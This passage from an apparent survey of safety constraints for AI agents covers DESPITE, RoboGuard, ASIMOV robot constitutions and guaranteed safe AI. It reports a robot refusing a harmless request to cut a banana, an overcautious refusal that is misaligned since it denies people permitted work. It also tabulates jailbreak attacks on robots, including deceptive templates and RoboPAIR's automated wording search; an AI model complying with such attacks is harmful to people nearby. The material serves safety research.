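With these invented numbers, loosening the rule would safely recover at most two tasks, and recovering any others would bring the harm back. Failing to find a safe solution does not prove that none exists, so outside small models the first row is an upper limit on the number of tasks with no safe solution.

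To measure how much a rule reduces usefulness, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the rule, and count the tasks it completes without doing harm. The tasks should come from records of what users actually ask for, including requests with no safe solution. Researchers should also record extra steps, waiting time and requests for human approval, since a rule can waste users' time without changing how many tasks the agent completes. If several rules will run together, researchers have to test them together.

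Measuring how much a constraint lowers the success rate takes many tasks. At a success rate of 90%, a sample of 52 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 3,500 tasks. Running the same tasks with and without the constraint reduces the number needed, because most tasks will turn out the same either way.

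## Whether anyone can write the rule and model the world well enough

Proofs about plans and shields establish that an agent obeys a particular specification as long as the world behaves as a particular model allows. People who distrust these guarantees usually accept the mathematics, but doubt that anyone can define harm or describe the world completely enough for the proofs to matter outside a test environment.

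### A missing harm, a missing effect and a mistaken belief

Suppose the disk agent has to keep every irreplaceable file on disk or on tape. It can obey this rule and still do damage in three ways:

- *Unlisted harm.* The law requires the company to keep its logs for a year. Nobody told the designer, who labelled old.log disposable, so the agent deletes it.
- *Omitted effect.* When the tape is full, archive(f) overwrites the oldest file on it, but the domain model says only that the action adds a copy. The agent archives paper.tex and destroys the only copy of last year's accounts.
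- *Misperceived state.* The tape's index lists a paper.tex that is really another user's file with the same name. The agent concludes that the manuscript has a backup and deletes it.

The table shows how well a constraint works in each place it can be applied when the rule or the model of the world is imperfect. Domain restriction has two rows because removing an action and adding a precondition to it give different results.

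| Constraint | Unlisted harm | Omitted effect | Misperceived state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action removed | holds for that action | holds for that action | holds for that action |
| Precondition added | fails | fails | fails |
| Outcome constraint | fails | fails | fails |
| Plan filter | fails, unless a reviewer notices the harm | fails if it uses the planner's model | fails |
| Shield | fails | fails | holds if it inspects the tape itself |
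| Penalty | fails | holds if the agent learns from real losses | fails |

Removing an action works in every column because the designer doesn't have to know why the action is dangerous, but it also rules out every useful plan that needs the action.

A check just before the deletion could compare the copy on tape with the original to expose the mix-up over names, but a check that reads the same index as the agent would repeat its mistake. A reinforcement learning agent that practised on the real tape would be penalised when the accounts disappeared, so it could learn about the overwriting without anyone describing it. It would have to destroy some files first, as would a shield learned from experience. Inverse reward design might also help with the logs, since it makes an agent cautious about anything its designer's tests did not cover.

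A very accurate model can still cause these failures. If a model correctly predicts the effects of 999 actions out of 1,000 but is wrong about archiving to a full tape, the agent may take that one action every night. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy does not establish safety, because errors in observations, the recorded state or the predicted effects can all lead to unsafe decisions.

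### DESPITE: dangers that nobody points out

If designers can't list every harm, the planner has to recognise some of them itself. Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, the collection of robot tasks that includes the knife and the child, to measure how well language models do this.

Every task has a danger counter $d$, which starts at zero. Certain actions have a danger condition $c_a$, and taking such an action while its condition is true raises the counter by $\delta_a$:

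$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_{a_i} & \text{if } c_{a_i} \text{ is true in state } s_{i-1} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Putting the knife on the table increases the counter's value only if a child is near the table. The language model's input includes the child's location but not the counter or the conditions. The checking program runs the plan and reads the counter. A filter that judged only the instruction would not flag it, since the user asks for something harmless and even mentions the child.

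Zhang and colleagues report safety, which requires a plan to reach the goal without harm, and feasibility, which requires only that it reach the goal. A third measure, safety intention, also covers plans that do not work. To compute it, the program forces each action's preconditions to be true, skips any action that does not exist, and checks whether the counter ever rises.

They tested 23 models on the harder subset of 1,044 tasks. These are six of them:

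| Model | Feasibility | Safety | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Zhang and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro Preview's share of dangerous plans at 28.3% in their abstract and 28.7% in their results. Both figures cover only the harder subset of the 12,279 tasks. The published rates are consistent with 744 safe plans, 296 dangerous ones and 4 that did not work. On those counts, 28.3% is the share of dangerous plans alone, and 28.7% also includes the plans that did not work.

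Larger models plan much better but are only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among the 18 models with public weights, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to feasibility, 12.0 to safety and only 4.5 to safety intention. Zhang and colleagues find that safety is roughly the product of the other two scores:

$$\text{safety} \approx \text{feasibility} \times \text{safety intention}$$

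They conclude that large models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

The conclusion is probably right, but the safety intention score may overstate weaker models' awareness of danger, since a muddled plan can avoid a danger by accident. Llama 3.1 405B scored 52% on safety intention, yet only 41% of its working plans were safe. Awareness of danger may therefore improve somewhat faster with model size than the score does. However, when Zhang and colleagues read 50 plans by hand, their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger matched the score every time.

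Safety intention also depends on more than model size. Three commercial models that reason before answering (GPT-5 and two Gemini models) scored between 71% and 81% on it, while all the others scored below 57%. Reasoning alone does not explain the gap, because it raised DeepSeek V3.2's feasibility score by about 48 points but its safety intention score by only about 10. Something in the three models' training presumably helped, but their developers have not published enough detail to show what.

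### Manners are harder than knives

DESPITE also includes normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or breaking a social norm. In one task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of those with normative dangers.

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the whole collection to see what made tasks hard. Tasks with normative dangers made up 18% of those that all seven models planned safely and 40% of those that none did. The normative tasks needed fewer actions on average (4.3, compared with 5.2), so plan length does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a robot can detect a hot pan with a sensor but has to infer whether somebody has consented or whether this is a bad moment. Designers face the same difficulty when they write rules, since "do not interrupt"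 is harder to define than "do not touch the pan".

Irrelevant actions also made the models less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 of them to each of 50 tasks, the average safety score fell by 18.6 points. GPT-5 mini's safety score fell by 22.9 points, though it still reached nearly every goal. A real computer offers thousands of irrelevant commands, so these scores may overstate how safe the models would be in practice.

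A designer who relies on the planner's own judgement would therefore be relying on something that, even in the best result, failed in about a fifth of the hard tasks. Mistral Large, which was not part of the main test, planned safely in only 64 of a sample of 100 easier tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Some of the dangers are minor or debatable, such as salting a dish without checking how salty it already is, and the study reports no human scores for comparison.

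Planning around a danger takes more than recognising it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models that perceived hazards well still refused almost no hazardous instructions. In another test, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer, but they finished fewer tasks. The planner's judgement is useful for harms that nobody listed, but it is a poor substitute for a rule when the designer already knows about the harm.

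### Formal descriptions that are valid but wrong

Zhang and colleagues' work on DESPITE provides evidence on whether a machine can write the rules. A language model drafted 33,728 planning tasks with formal danger conditions, each based on a household planning task, a social norm from a database, or a record of an injury treated in an American emergency department. Of these drafts, 46% failed automatic checks, which included whether a planner could find both a safe and an unsafe plan. People then read the rest and rejected another third because the danger was incomplete, illogical or implausible. For drafts based on social norms, the figure was 55%.

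The reviewers were deliberately strict, and the model that wrote the drafts was cheap, at about one cent per accepted task. Even so, thousands of descriptions ran without error but were wrong in ways that only a reader noticed. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from the Planetarium test, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated written descriptions into a planning language. A planner could solve 94% of the translations, but only 25% meant the same as the original. Given one of the other solvable translations, a planner would have solved the wrong problem without any sign of an error.

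### RoboGuard: general rules for a particular room

A person can write a general rule such as "do not harm anyone" but can't foresee every room a robot will enter. In RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, people write the general rules and a language model works out what those rules require in the room the robot is in.

The designer supplies a description of the robot and a few rules. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot moves, it builds a map of regions and objects. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons about each rule in turn, and writes a formula in temporal logic for each. RoboGuard joins them together:

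$$\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \varphi^{(1)} \land \varphi^{(2)} \land \dots \land \varphi^{(n)}$$

If a person is standing in region 2, for example, the model might write $G\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 2)}$, which means that the robot must never go there. This model never sees the user's messages, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the program substitutes one that does.

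Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formula $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposed. They add that safety then depends on whether the formula matches what the designer meant. Their main tests used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, in three simulated settings each. RoboPAIR is a program that searches for wording that makes a robot comply.

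| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against RoboGuard itself | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with RoboGuard's internal state visible | – | 5.2% |

Because the second half of the system is provably correct, the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some tests, for instance, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly.

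RoboGuard can therefore reduce the problem of unlisted harms, at least when the harm falls under a general rule that someone wrote. It does not correct errors in perception. In a trial on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no rule against hitting anyone. It added one when the robot's sensors found a person. If the sensors had missed that person, the robot could have hit them while following every rule RoboGuard had generated. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as a limitation.

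It is also unclear how much RoboGuard limits the robot's usefulness. The robot completed all the safe tasks with it on, but there were only ten, and they involved locating objects and inspecting harmless areas.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind has tried to generate the general rules too. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a list of such rules, written in ordinary language, a constitution. They put it at the start of a model's prompt and ask the model whether a proposed instruction violates it.

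The rules come from imagined accidents. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, one model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. A model then writes situations for the new picture, instructions that would be good or bad in each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another step merges thousands of rules into a list of, say, 32 or 128, removing duplicates and conflicts.

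In the next step, called auto-amending, a language model looks for a case in which following a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The accompanying ASIMOV benchmark has almost 3 million instructions in about 514,000 situations, but nearly all are for training. People labelled 1,140 answers in the test set. The researchers compared 339 constitutions by how often one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the same verdicts as people. In "adversary" mode, they also told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey the constitution.

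| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal mode, that constitution improved on having none by only about four points. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the question, because the model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is vaguer. The constitution was also chosen as the best of 339 on the same test, which biases its score upward. In normal mode, a two-sentence constitution did just as well as one the length of a short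 book.

The long constitution did much better in adversary mode. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing whatever the model's values are, unlike "act as a good person would". So detailed rules are mainly worth having when the designer doesn't trust the model that interprets them, and short ones may be enough otherwise.

Adding exceptions did not always help. Five rounds of amendments raised one generated constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect, because some cases will always fall outside it. They say people should review and edit any constitution before using it. People also corrected Soteria's machine-drafted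 rules.

### When the rule is right and the robot can't apply it

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, measures knowledge of a rule separately from the ability to apply it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit.

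With written scenarios, the best models identified the likely injury 92% of the time, but the top score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Replacing the text with video lowered accuracy at recognising risks by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

In the image tests, the model's instructions include a complete and precise rule. In one, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and may not lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects it may lift. The models violated such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many of the errors must have come from misjudging weight, shape or balance from a picture, and rewording the rule would not correct those.

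Jindal and colleagues found that all the models did better with more time to reason, and that models trained on worked examples of such limits beat every commercial model tested. Google DeepMind uses the benchmark for both training and testing. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company trained its reasoning models for robots on questions of the same type. This is a sensible use of the data, but a higher score may then partly reflect familiarity with the format.

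The newest version is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is directly relevant to misperception, because an agent that notices it is unsure about the tape can ask before it deletes anything. Parada calls the accompanying model Google DeepMind's safest for robots so far but gives no scores for the new benchmark.

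### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of AI systems should produce the model and the specification explicitly and prove something about them. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system and its surroundings can affect each other
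- a safety specification, which states the property the system must have
- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the disk agent, the world model would cover everything that can happen to the disk and the tape, and the specification would require that no irreplaceable file disappears from both. The verifier might then show that the chance of a violation in a year is at most $\varepsilon$.

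The demand on the world model is severe. It should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. A short calculation shows why so much depends on this. Let $\delta$ be the probability that something happens during the year that the model does not allow. A violation either happens along with such an event or happens within the model, so

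$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

A stronger proof makes $\varepsilon$ smaller but doesn't change $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the user is guaranteed only that the chance of a violation is at most about 1%. The inequality also assumes that the specification covers the harm. If the specification doesn't prohibit deleting the company's logs, deleting them would not count as a violation.

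This objection is strongest for general-purpose systems. Engineers can reasonably expect to model a disk and a tape drive. If the specification were that a system must harm nobody, the model would have to cover how people react to what the system writes, how other software behaves and, for some tasks, how the human body works. Nobody has such a model, and it isn't clear how anyone would estimate $\delta$ for one. Allowing for extra possible outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the model allows almost anything to happen, the verifier can't approve useful actions. The disk agent's shield had this problem when its designer assumed that another program might erase the tape at any moment.

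Part of the reply is in the definition, which does not require a complete world model. The detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system, so a developer could start with a narrow system and a property that engineers know how to model. The definition also allows several world models with a probability for each. For example, the verifier might find no risk if nothing erases the tape and a 50% risk if a nightly job erases it. If the designer gives the nightly job a probability of 1%, the combined risk is 0.5%. This method accounts for doubt about possibilities that somebody has thought of, but it gives no probability to any others.

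Defenders can add that every method, including testing, makes assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people inspect them. This is a strong argument for writing the model down, but a weaker one for calling the result a guarantee.

By 2026, small systems combined a model, a specification and a way to check them. Tempest computes the probability of an accident from a model and a specification, although it has to list every state. Soteria proves that an airline agent's plan follows the policy if the tools behave as described. Neither has a model of an open environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn such models themselves, refining a predictive model while they build a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites early supporting results, including learned models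 whose error researchers can measure, but presents the overall approach as a vision. Yu likewise writes that researchers still need to measure how a model's test performance relates to a system's safety in operation.

### What would settle the question

With little effort, researchers could repeat DESPITE and tell the models the danger conditions in half of the tasks. If violations nearly disappeared in that half, the main obstacle would be writing the rules. If many remained, better rules would not be enough, and the planner would need a check that it can't bypass.

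Finding out whether people can ever finish writing the rules takes longer. A team would write rules for a real workplace, build a model of it, and let an agent work there for a year under close supervision. A separate group would record every harmful incident and near miss, and sort them into unlisted harms, omitted effects and misperceived states. The team would correct its rules and model after each incident or near miss.

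The records would show whether the list of harms was nearing completion. A standard method in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If $N$ is the number of incidents and $N_1$ the number of kinds that occurred exactly once,

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If 30 of 200 incidents were each the only one of their kind, about 15% of further incidents would be of a new kind. Designers could learn from experience to write adequate rules for that workplace if this figure fell towards zero over the year, but not if it stayed at 15%, however careful they were. The estimate assumes that the workplace doesn't change, so the team would have to start again when the agent received new tools.

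The same trial could test a guarantee. If the verifier had put the risk at no more than 0.01% per task and the agent broke the specification in 0.3% of tasks, $\delta$ would be at least 0.29%, nearly all of it due to the model. Confirming a risk as low as 0.01% is much harder because it would take about 30,000 independent tasks with no violations.
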